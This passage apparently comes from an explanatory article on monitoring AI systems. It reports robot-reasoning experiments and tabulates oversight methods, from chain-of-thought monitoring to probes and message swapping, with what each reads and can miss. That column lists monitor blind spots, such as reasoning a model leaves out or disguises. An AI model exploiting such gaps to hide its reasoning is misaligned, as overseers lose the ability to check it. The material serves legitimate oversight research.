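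The kind of text that helped is also less useful to a supervisor. In one test, a model without written reasoning succeeded 19.0% of the time. Adding descriptions of the gripper's movement raised that rate by 4.1 percentage points, and adding a predicted path raised it by 4.8, while adding only a statement of the goal lowered it by 1.2. A supervisor would most like to read the goal, but developers training for performance have more reason to keep a description of the gripper's next few centimetres of movement.

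### Comparing the methods

Only methods for reading words have been used extensively on leading models. Google calls monitoring written reasoning one of its most effective techniques, according to thezvi. Methods for reading vectors exist for every part of a brain-inspired design, but researchers have mostly tried them on small systems or on models that began as language models.

| Method | What it reads | What it can miss | Largest system in these tests |
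|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a chain of thought | Reasoning that the model writes | Reasoning that the model leaves out or disguises | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Jacobian lens | Words that the model is poised to say | Practised behaviour and other processing outside the J-space | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Turning latent reasoning into words | Steps encoded in vectors | Unexpected steps, especially behind wrong answers | 1 billion parameters (Dilgren and Wiegreffe) |
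| Probe | One behaviour that researchers have labelled | Anything they haven't labelled | 1 billion parameters (Ferreira and colleagues) |
| Decoding a workspace into an image or description | The contents of the shared vector | Whether the decoder added a detail, and whether the system uses it | Small research models |
| Swapping a message | What the receiver does with the message | Messages whose location or possible effects are unknown | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
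| Finding and steering concepts in a robot policy | Features linked to movement | When each input matters during a task | OpenVLA, 7 billion parameters |
| Reading a robot's written reasoning | The stated reasons for a movement | Decisions that don't depend on the words | Alpamayo |
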